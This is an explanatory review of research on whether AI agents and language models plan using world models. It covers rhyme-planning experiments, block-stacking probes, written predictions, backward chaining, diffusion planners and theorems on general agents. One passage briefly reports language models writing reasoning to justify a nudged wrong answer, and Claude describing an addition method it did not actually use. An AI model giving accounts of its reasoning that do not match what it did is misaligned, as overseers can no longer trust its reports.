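*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning universal, based on tests of 23 open language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers added a pattern of activity for a different rhyme near the end of a couplet's first line, the second line tended to end with that rhyme. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete the second line. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in that line had led up to it.

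However, the edit that worked in every model was made at the last word of the first line, which is a poor place to look for a plan. If the line ends in "fright" and researchers change the activity there to fit "fear", the network may process the line as though it ended in "fear", and use that word to select a rhyme only when it has to produce one. The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound to rhyme with.

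In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the activity at one position with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Switched after edit at the last word | Switched after edit at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
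| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only the larger Gemma model used it there. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer of the rhyme from the last word to the line break in this model to five attention heads. Their main results come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is too large for the small sample to explain. *What's the plan?* supports this finding, since editing the line break had a pronounced effect only in this model and in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

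Hanna and Ameisen found how the Qwen 3 models rhyme without a plan for the whole line. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause the network to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line. Steering a model towards a new rhyme changed its last word in up to about 40 percent of cases. But with the steering still on, the model produced a word with the new rhyme just as often after the line's original wording as after the wording it had written under steering, so the new wording apparently didn't prepare for the rhyme.

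That seems to contradict the test in which models completed the second line without seeing the first. One possible reason is that strong steering produces the new rhyme after almost any wording, which would hide a small benefit from better preparation. The Qwen models do plan over shorter distances. The 14-billion-parameter model reliably writes "an" before "accountant", and its couplets sometimes contain features that prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

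Size helps within a model family but doesn't determine whether a model plans, since Gemma did better than a Llama model more than twice its size. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

### Correct plans and knowledge of the rules

Rhyming requires little of a world model. But in a block-stacking puzzle, each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block from the table only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Afterwards, the arm is holding the block, and the block is no longer on the table. The preconditions and effects of all the actions make up the transition model.

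In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether a language model learns such rules when it learns to write correct plans. They trained versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on three kinds of plan: random sequences of valid actions, random sequences that never return to an earlier state, and efficient plans from a conventional planning program. Each plan gave the goal, the starting state and the actions, but not the states in between.

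The researchers then stopped each new plan at a random step and listed every possible next action. They counted how often the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The table shows the results for three to five blocks and how often the same models reached the goal with six blocks.

| Training plans | Reached the goal | Ranked all valid actions first | Reached the goal with six blocks |
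|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% |
| Efficient | 100% | 9% | 59% |

The best planner was the worst at separating valid actions from invalid ones. The model trained on random plans was much better at this. It never reached the goal with six blocks, even though 72 percent of its plans contained only valid actions. The models ranked similarly on a second task, moving packages by plane.

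The 9 percent probably understates what the best planner has learned. Efficient plans contain no pointless actions, so training encouraged it to treat a valid but useless action much like an invalid one. But probes of internal activity could tell valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in all the models, and did well even with six to ten blocks.

Knowledge of the effects of actions was patchier. Probes could predict whether the arm would be empty after an action, but often not which block would be on which. Emami and colleagues note that uneven numbers of true and false examples may have made some facts harder for the probes to learn. Still, a planner that can't track which block is on which can't predict what most of its actions will do.

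So correct planning on familiar problems doesn't guarantee correct knowledge of the rules, at least in a form that simple probes or the model's own probabilities reveal. Even where the probes succeeded, they read the model's activity only after the researchers had added a particular action to the plan, much as Othello-GPT produces a new board only after somebody has supplied the move. Emami and colleagues also didn't edit this activity, so their results don't show whether the model uses its information about validity when it chooses an action.

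### Predictions in plain words

Some agents write their predictions down. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes WebDreamer as one of several systems that use an explicit world model to simulate how the environment would respond. If the surrounding program then scores the predictions and takes the action with the best one, we can see from the code that the choice depends on them, as in MuZero. This approach requires extra computation, and the simulator may not fit the agent that uses it.

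Zhang and colleagues instead trained a single language model with 2 billion parameters to do both jobs in mathematics and search tasks. Before each action, the model writes what it expects to happen, a few keywords for the main steps, and its estimated chance of success as a percentage. Training on examples in this format, followed by reinforcement learning, taught the model to write plausible predictions that were often wrong. The researchers therefore added an earlier training stage that used a large collection of recorded tasks with summaries of what happened next, so that the model learned to predict before it learned the format.

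In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its keywords turn up in what follows, and if its estimate of success is accurate. With q for the estimate and I equal to 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, the second reward is

I − (q − I)²

Suppose the agent's real chance of success is 70 percent. This reward averages 0.49 if the agent writes 70 percent and 0.40 if it writes 100 percent, so an honest estimate gets the highest average reward. The agent can satisfy the keywords more easily, because it can make some of its predictions come true by doing what it wrote.

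The finished agent did better than agents trained in other ways. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that written predictions helped. Their agents had to make items by combining others according to recipes, and those trained to write out how each step would change the state did better on long tasks than those that went straight to the next action. But when Emami and colleagues added the states to their training plans, the share of random block-stacking plans that reached the goal fell from 97 to 75 percent, perhaps because the longer texts needed more training.

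An agent that learns to predict may get better results without using its predictions to choose actions. The training may just give it better features, as with MR.Q, which learns a model but never looks ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' system, training also reinforces actions that follow a confident estimate, so the estimates could improve the policy even if the agent ignored them when it acted. That would be closer to background planning. The agent also writes a prediction for only one plan at a time, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it reasons fully about alternatives.

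A written prediction may even come after the decision. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers nudged language models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning to justify it. Lindsey and colleagues give a simpler example of words that don't match the underlying computation. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and separately finding its last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

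Written predictions are much easier to edit than hidden ones. Suppose an agent writes that searching a library catalogue has an 80 percent chance of finding the book it needs, and then runs the search. Researchers could change the text to say that the catalogue lists no books from the book's period and let the agent continue from there. If it still runs the search, its choice probably didn't depend on the prediction. If it turns to another source, it used the text, and the researchers could then vary the predicted results for each source to see whether the agent picks the source with the best prediction.

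An agent that ignored the edited text might still be relying on predictions in its hidden activity. Researchers have begun to turn such activity into words. Hanna and Ameisen describe how Pochinkov used a technique called Patchscopes to decode a new paragraph's topic from a language model's activity just before the paragraph began. In the maze, a reliable tool of this kind might produce "left leads to a dead end" while the agent was still at S. That would give researchers something to test without having to guess in advance which facts to train a probe for. But like a probe, the tool might have worked out the dead end itself from the layout. Researchers would still have to change the activity behind the sentence to find out whether the agent's turn depended on it.

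## Choosing well without simulating consequences

Researchers looked for predictions inside chess networks and language models, but a planner's predictions might be somewhere else. Some systems choose well with an external model, with a model they didn't have to learn, without stepping forward through time, or with no model at all. Some of these are real exceptions to the strongest form of the common view, that planning requires simulating consequences with an internal, learned model. In other cases, the part that seems to be missing is elsewhere.

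### Models outside the agent

Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model, built robots from layers of simple behaviours that link sensors to motors. One layer might turn the robot away from anything too close while another makes it wander. The robot acts, senses the result and reacts, so it doesn't need to predict that result. Critics took Brooks to reject all representation, but *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study, quotes his reply that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world".

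A robot like this could reach the goal in the two-route maze with the passage from A to G closed. It would go left, find the way blocked at A, come back and go right, taking two extra steps. The same approach fails in Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Trying an action shows exactly what it does, but the agent can try only one action at a time and can't always undo it. So Brooks's robots show that an agent can do without planning when mistakes do little harm, which is different from planning without a model.

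Tetris players also use the world in place of a prediction, but they do it while deciding where a piece should go. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes as they turned and placed falling pieces. If players turned a piece only after deciding where it should go, a piece with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players made more turns than that, and sometimes started before the whole piece was on the screen. Early turns can reveal a piece's full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner, and players made them more often when the visible part left both the shape and the position ambiguous.

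Turning a Tetris piece on the screen can take as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated from a pilot test with three players that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. A player who wants to know how a piece would look on its side can therefore turn it and see. This works because she can turn it back. She still has to judge whether the piece will fit before she drops it, because she can't undo a drop.

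Some recent AI agents use an outside simulator instead. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a web agent that is about to click "Purchase" first gets a prediction of the resulting page from another system, and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an unintended charge. The agents in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) try out calls to software tools in a world model, revise their plans using the simulated results, and pick a final plan before making any real calls. *PhysMent* (2026) lets a language model work on physics problems by changing and observing a simulated scene until it gives an answer or runs out of turns.

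The obvious reply is that the web agent still uses a world model, but the model is now outside the agent. The agent's choice depends on a predicted page, and it would lose that prediction if the simulator were disconnected. This is a good reply, and it means that whether the model is internal matters less than it seems to. Researchers who searched only the agent's own activity would miss the model it plans with.

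An agent with access to a simulator may not use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with a world model available hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted its results. Networks can similarly fail to use information in their own layers.

### Models that nobody had to learn

The word "learned" is the easiest to drop. McDermott (1999) defines the classical planning problem as finding a sequence of actions that makes a given statement true, with perfect information about the starting state and the effects of every action. A programmer supplies a classical planner's whole transition model. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, learned to judge positions in Go, chess and shogi, but its designers supplied the rules its search used. It would be very odd to say that MuZero planned and AlphaZero didn't just because MuZero learned its model.

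A person had to learn the rules before typing them in, but that concerns where the model came from. The word "learned" is useful for networks trained on reward alone, which have no model unless they learn one.

### Working backwards from the goal

A planner doesn't have to start from the present. In backward chaining, or goal regression, it starts with what it wants to be true and asks which actions could bring that about and what they would need. For one action, the rule is

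needed before = (needed after − what the action makes true) + the action's preconditions

as long as the action doesn't undo anything else that is needed afterwards. In the two-route maze with the passage from A to G closed, an agent at S would reason as follows.

| Needed | Action that achieves it | Needed before that |
|---|---|---|
| At G | Go on from A | At A, with the passage to G open |
| Passage from A to G open | None | The chain ends |
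| At G | Go on from C | At C |
| At C | Go on from B | At B |
| At B | Turn right at S | At S, which is already true |

The agent reads the plan from the bottom up: turn right, go on, go on. If the passage were open, the chain through A would reach S after two steps and the chain through C after three, so an agent that extended both chains at the same rate would find the shorter route first. If the maze had a lever that opened the passage, "passage open" would become a subgoal, and the agent might head for the lever.

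Backward chaining can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the goal. A delivery robot in a building with a thousand doors would only consider doors on some route to its destination. The method works badly in chess, because there are too many possible checkmates to start from. *Goal Regression* presents a provably sound and complete version, meaning that its plans work and that it finds one whenever one exists. The blog post *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* reports that regression and another technique from a 1972 paper significantly outperform some highly engineered modern planners. The Sokoban network extends paths backward from targets as well as forward from boxes, which suggests that training can produce something similar to backward chaining.

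Other planners use constraints to fill in the unknown places on a route. A chart of early planning programs by Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) includes several that work with constraints. In the maze, a constraint solver could look for a three-step route that starts at S, ends at G and uses only open passages. It could start with the second place after S, which comes just before G. That place can't be A, so it must be C, and the place before C must be B.

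Planning as inference turns the question into one about probability. The agent supposes that it will reach the goal and asks which action it probably took:

P(a | goal) = P(goal | a) · P(a) / P(goal)

Suppose the agent initially considers both turns equally likely, the passage from A to G is open half the time, and the right-hand route always works. Given that the agent reached G, the probability that it turned right is (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or two thirds, so the agent turns right.

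### Refining a whole route at once

Diffusion planners depart furthest from planning one step after another. They use the technique behind many image generators, which start with random noise and gradually remove it to produce a picture. Janner, Du and colleagues applied this technique to trajectories in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), so that generating a trajectory and planning one become almost the same process.

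*PC-Diffuser* (2026) describes how this works for a vehicle. The trajectory is a list of positions and headings at successive moments, and all of them start as noise. At each round, a network estimates the noise in the whole list, and the planner uses that estimate to work out what the clean trajectory might be:

clean = (noisy − √(1 − ᾱ) · noise) / √ᾱ

Here ᾱ is close to 1 when little noise remains and close to 0 when the numbers are almost all noise. Suppose ᾱ is 0.36, one of the noisy numbers is 2.4, and the network estimates its noise at 1.5. The clean value is then (2.4 − 0.8 × 1.5) / 0.6 = 2, which might mean two metres ahead. The planner moves the list part of the way towards such values and repeats the process. It works out the vehicle's position three seconds from now at the same time as its position one second from now.

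The planner needs a goal to produce a good trajectory rather than just a plausible one. The walking-robot planner in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) adjusts its trajectories towards higher reward after each round and enforces constraints on them. It also generates several trajectories, scores them and picks the best, so it is clearly comparing predicted outcomes, even though it didn't produce any of them one time step at a time.

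All these methods rely on knowledge of transitions. Backward chaining uses the same list of passages as a forward search but works back from the goal. The inference needs the probability that each turn leads to the goal. A diffusion network has learned from recorded trajectories which states tend to follow which, so it would change a route that jumped from A to C, where there is no passage. Unlike a transition model, the network mixes what is possible with what the recorded agents usually did.

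These planners do simulate consequences, if that means working out, in any order, which states would follow from actions not yet taken. They are exceptions only to the narrower idea that a planner must start from the present and step forward. Backward chaining is another case where an agent can use a model without predicting the result of each option. In the closed maze, the agent can turn right without working out where turning left would lead, so researchers who probed for the result of turning left might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it doesn't plan.

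### A stored response for every situation

A table that lists an action for each situation is the most direct challenge to the idea that planning requires a model, because an agent can look up what to do without predicting what will happen. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed plans that specify a reaction to every anticipated situation instead of one fixed sequence of actions. If something unexpected moves a block, the robot reacts to the new arrangement. Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans would be far too big. With n independent yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, so 30 sensors give about a billion.

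A box-pushing puzzle like Sokoban shows how fast this grows. On an open board of eight squares by eight with fixed targets, a position consists of the squares with boxes and the square with the player. With k identical boxes, the number of positions is

C(64, k) · (64 − k)

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k squares for the boxes, and 64 − k is the number of squares left for the player.

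| Boxes | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,032 |
| 2 | 124,992 |
| 4 | 38,122,560 |
| 7 | 35,409,322,944 |

Some of these positions are unsolvable, but the table covers only one layout. If the four targets could also be anywhere, a table for four boxes would need about 24 trillion entries, without counting layouts with different walls. The Sokoban agent that Guez and colleagues trained on four boxes can't have been looking up its moves, because it did only slightly worse with seven boxes, where the table for a single layout would need more than 900 times as many entries as with four.

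But an agent can respond correctly to every situation without storing the responses in a table. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument applies to arbitrary functions, and that real tasks have structure that makes them much simpler. Ginsberg had used the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of labelled blocks. He ran it with 45 blocks, and it acts correctly in all of their about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Apart from its visual system, Blockhead is a circuit of 152 logic gates.

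Blockhead tracks a few places in the picture with movable markers. It finds the bottom block of the stack to copy, then finds another block with the same label. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and goes on to the next label up. It never represents the arrangement of all the blocks or predicts a new one. The program relies heavily on its visual system, which Chapman let read the blocks' positions directly from the computer's data, but that doesn't give it a transition model.

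Schoppers's plans were also smaller than the number of situations suggests. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers calculated that a world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but plan size grows only as N³, because one rule can refer to "any block" instead of naming each. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729.

So the size argument works against tables but not compact rules. A better reply is that a planner constructs a universal plan from descriptions of what each action does. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) accepts that the plan stores reactions to save time later. Such a plan holds answers worked out in advance, as do a successor representation and a policy distilled from search.

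That reply doesn't cover every case. Training on reward can produce stored responses without a planner at any stage, as it did for the model-free agent in the maze. Chapman did some of the thinking for Blockhead, but he didn't run a planner over its 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead really does choose well in new situations without a model. It succeeds because stacking blocks this way doesn't take foresight. There is always room on the table, so no move can spoil the task. In Sokoban, by contrast, moving one box out of the way can trap another.

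Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that, for classical planning problems in general, no universal plan can be small, run fast and always reach a reachable goal unless the "polynomial hierarchy" in complexity theory collapses, which is widely conjectured not to happen. Here "small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

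The task becomes easy in principle if we remove the limit on either space or time. With unlimited space, the agent can store the right action for every state in an enormous decision tree. With unlimited time, it can run a planner at every step and take the first action of the shortest plan. It needs the shortest plan because an agent that accepted any working plan might flip a switch on, plan again, flip it off, and repeat this forever.

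### Filling in what the agent can't see

A stored response is also no use to an agent that can't tell which situation it is in. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, used this limitation to test whether a model can arise without training in prediction. At each step, their agent saw its environment only with probability p. Otherwise, it received the output of a second network, which took the agent's previous observation, real or generated, and its last action as inputs. The agent couldn't tell real observations from generated ones. The researchers trained both networks together on reward alone and never rewarded the second for predicting correctly.

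In one task, the agent had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung up and stayed balanced. It still succeeded when it saw only a tenth of the frames, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw a twentieth. To find out what the second network had learned, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside it and then tried them on the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. The generated world was wrong in places, and in one case the pole came to rest at a slight angle. Even so, the best of these networks worked better for training policies than a network of the same size trained to predict the next observation, though not better than one ten times wider. When the agent could see most of the time, it neither needed nor learned a model.

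In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical second network predicted the view well after moves down or right, but not after other moves. A different network design produced predictions that nobody could interpret, yet its agents did almost as well, perhaps because the policy used the predictions only as features. In a racing game, the agent could still drive with 70 percent of the frames missing. Its second network predicted bends in the road, though it sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there until the next real frame corrected the error.

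These results show that reward alone can produce something like a forward model, but the designers had made a place for it by giving the second network an observation and an action as input and having it output another observation. The agent uses that output to estimate its present situation after it has acted. Nothing in the design has it try two actions in the model and compare them. In the grid world, an agent that tried to do so would get poor predictions for half of the directions it could move in. The world model is therefore useful without planning, although the agent's choices still depend on what the model predicts.

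### The words that can go

The claim hardly needs the words "internal" and "learned", because a choice can depend on a model wherever the model is and however it arose. It doesn't need "simulating" either, if that means predicting step by step from the present. It does need "model", at least in the sense of knowledge about what actions lead to. Without that requirement, the claim would cover Blockhead and every agent with good habits, leaving nothing to dispute.

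A planner chooses by working out what to do from knowledge of what actions lead to. This is a reasonable definition of planning, but it can't be tested. The claim worth testing is that agents have to choose this way in tasks with too many situations to store and no simple rule that always works. Jonsson and colleagues' proof supports part of this claim, since an agent that is neither huge nor limited to a quick calculation could use a longer calculation to plan. But the proof doesn't show that the longer calculation must use a transition model. It also covers planning problems in general, so a particular task may still have a simple rule. For example, Ginsberg thought that spelling "fruitcake" was a hard case, but Chapman took only a day to write Blockhead, a program that solves it with simple rules.

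## Whether broad competence implies a world model

Blockhead can do without a model because it only copies stacks of blocks. An agent that pursues many different goals in the same environment can't as easily rely on one set of simple rules. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent encode an approximate transition model, whatever its design or training. Their proof is the best formal support so far for the idea that capable agents need world models, but it leaves open whether those agents use the models to plan.

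### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent always sees the current state, never chooses at random, and can get from any state to any other. That last condition excludes a single Sokoban level, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, unless restarting the level counts as a move. The two-route maze meets the condition if the agent can walk back along the passages.

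A goal is a set of states or actions that the agent has to reach now, on the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth n is the number of subgoals in it. Goals can also be alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A good robot picks whichever is more likely to work.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less,

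P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 54 percent of the time. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

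The table gives the largest possible error in four cases.

| P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must still encode fairly accurate probabilities if it does so for goals 501 steps deep. In the last row, however, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so an agent could choose perfectly among goals of the depth in that row without knowing that a floor gives way one time in a hundred.

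### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by describing an algorithm that recovers the probabilities. Suppose the passage from A to G has a faulty door that opens on 30 percent of pushes, and a researcher wants to learn that rate from the agent. She tells it to push the door ten times, returning to A whenever it gets through. If the agent's first turn at S is left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times, and if its first turn is right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than k times. The agent can't influence the door, so the best it can do is pick the more likely outcome.

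| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

The researcher raises k until the agent switches, which happens at 3, and estimates the probability as 3/10. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would have produced the same switch, but with 100 pushes the range shrinks to about one percentage point. A less reliable agent makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.5, it can pick an option only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

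A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, with one subgoal for the first turn and two for each push. The same method explains why rare transitions can go unnoticed. With 25 pushes, a perfect agent bets that the door will never open whenever the chance of a single push opening it is between zero and about 0.027.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes simpler goals that reveal more. The agent chooses between two goals: the door opens on one push, or it stays shut for s pushes in a row. The door opens on one push with probability 0.3. It stays shut for three pushes with probability 0.34 and for four with probability 0.24, so the agent switches to the first goal when s reaches four. A switch at four is only consistent with an opening probability between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten pushes gave.

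### Recovering a 20-state world

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. The researchers trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

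| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a limit on the average failure rate and also covers agents that randomize their choices.

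The errors hardly fall beyond a depth of about 100, probably because the agents themselves had learned the probabilities imprecisely. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. So the algorithm seems to have recovered nearly everything the best-trained agents had learned.

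However, each of these agents built an explicit model from its random steps and used it to calculate its choices. The algorithm had no access to these models, so the experiment shows that it can extract a model from an agent that has one and uses it. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would come to encode one.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about agents that pursue only goals they have to reach on the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, one cannot infer any bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to one of the states it wants, but not how likely. For example, if pushing is more likely than kicking to open a door, the agent pushes, whether the probabilities are 90 and 20 percent or 51 and 50 percent.

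The proof relies on the extreme case of an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so we can't learn anything from the agent's choices. When actions have different effects, a short-sighted agent may still have to know a great deal. With 20 states, there are more than a million sets of states it might want to reach, and it needs to know the best action for each. So it has to know what its actions tend to lead to, though it doesn't need the probabilities.

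An agent with only one goal also reveals little, however far ahead it looks. If there are 20 states and five actions, and the agent's action depends only on the current state, it follows one of 5²⁰ possible policies. Learning which one gives a researcher at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to determine hundreds of probabilities. The algorithm needs an agent with many goals because the researcher learns so little from each choice.

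### Agents that can't see where they are

Cifuentes extended the result to agents that choose at random and agents that can't fully observe their environment. For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always does at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices carry no information about the environment. The guarantee is also looser. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent with 25 attempts, the largest error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

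The extension to hidden states is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent needs to think only about its first move. After that it can wander at random, since it will keep coming back to the door and there is no time limit. It may achieve its goal without noticing. It only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks alike wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities.

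Nayebi avoids some of this by testing predictions about observations. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a certain observation. Suppose two corridors look identical, but going left leads to the goal 90 percent of the time in one and 10 percent of the time in the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both, it places the same bets in both and is right half the time on average. An agent that remembered which corridor it was in would be right 90 percent of the time, so the forgetful agent is right about 44 percent less often. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore keep track of where it has been.

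In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion for environments that researchers can restart. They use the restarts to return the agent to the same point and query it again.

These are sound arguments that an agent needs memory and predictive information, but Nayebi's tests measure prediction almost directly. The agent's bet doesn't affect its environment, and the test fixes its actions. Good results therefore show that the agent can predict, but not that it would use its predictions to choose actions if it were free to. Nayebi accepts that the conclusions depend on the tasks, and that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish "internal states that are never tested by the goals".

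### A table that satisfies the theorem

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". For example, a lookup table that met the theorem's conditions would encode a world model without using it to plan.

Suppose an agent has a table with one line for each value of k in the door task. The lines for 0, 1 and 2 read "turn right", and the lines for 3 to 9 read "turn left". The agent could have filled it in by trial and error, trying both turns many times for each k and keeping the one that succeeded more often. When the researcher gives it a goal, it finds the matching line and makes the turn listed there. She sees it switch at 3 and recovers a probability of 0.3. But the table doesn't contain that number, and it is the researcher, not the agent, who compares one line with another.

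Improving the algorithm would not help, because the theorem's assumptions about the agent concern only its behaviour. If a lookup table and a planner make the same choices for every goal, both meet the assumptions and the algorithm extracts the same model from both. The theorem therefore cannot establish any difference between them, and neither can the extensions by Cifuentes and Nayebi.

The agent's choices determine the probabilities, much as a gambler's bets reveal what odds he would accept. This doesn't require a separate part of the agent where the probabilities are stored, so "contain" is a slightly misleading word for what the theorem establishes. The conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), has "need" in its title instead.

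Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable network's activations must encode the model, because the activations produce the policy. This is true of the network's activity across all its goals together, but during any one decision the activity only has to determine that decision. When the table agent reads the line for k = 3, nothing in its activity represents the other lines. Similarly, a network might store the model across its weights and activate only a fragment of it at a time. A probe could then miss a model that the algorithm recovers.

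### Whether limited memory forces an agent to use a model

A table covering the goals used in the proof could easily be stored, even if a table for every possible goal could not. With 20 states, five actions and 25 attempts, it would need 20 × 5 × 20 × 25 = 50,000 entries for first moves. Another 400 entries would give the direction to take from any state to reach any other. After its first move, the agent only has to keep returning to the right state and repeating the right action.

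The theorem as stated covers far more goals than the proof uses. The 20-state environment has 100 state-action pairs, and a subgoal can be any set of them, so there are about 10³⁰ possible subgoals. No table could have a line for each, so an agent that handles all these goals has to compute its choices from something much smaller.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that a regulator, a device such as a thermostat that keeps something steady, must have the same structure as the system it regulates if it is as successful and as simple as possible. People still cite this "good regulator theorem" to show that control requires a model, but Richens and colleagues point out that it establishes much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible has a fixed response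 to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as the model. The response can be the same for every state, so a heater that is always on would count as having a model if it kept a room at a steady 45 degrees.

johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the argument by adding limited memory. Imagine that an agent can study the maze and take notes, but has to put the maze out of sight before it learns where the goal is. It then chooses its turns from the notes alone. If the goal is always G, the note "left" or "right" is enough. If the goal could be anywhere, and every difference in layout matters for some goal, the notes have to distinguish every layout. The shortest notes that always allow the best choice then contain the layout, as far as the agent could make it out, and nothing else.

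This comes closer than the recovery theorem to showing that an agent consults a model. The notes are the agent's only source of information about the maze, so its turns must depend on them, and notes on which passages connect which places amount to a transition model. But the agent might still use a table that lists a turn for every combination of notes and goal, without working out where any turn leads. The repaired theorem also applies only to agents that choose optimally and carry no unnecessary information. Trained networks usually choose suboptimally and have enough capacity to store information they don't need.

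### Choosing between goals the agent has never seen

New goals are a bigger problem for a table than limited memory is. The 50,000 lines encode all 2,000 transition probabilities of the 20-state environment, so a researcher could extract them and plan for any goal. But the agent can only read lines, and if she asks it to choose between two unfamiliar sequences of subgoals, no line covers that choice, even though the table encodes the probabilities needed to make it.

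Success at new goals is stronger evidence of a world model for some goals than for others. An agent could reach a new destination by following stored directions, or adapt to new rewards by using a successor representation. Choosing between two unfamiliar sequences is harder, because the agent has to judge which is more likely to succeed, and each may involve several uncertain steps. The simplest general method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in each sequence and compare the results. The model-based agents in the 20-state experiment did this, which is a clear case of consulting a model.

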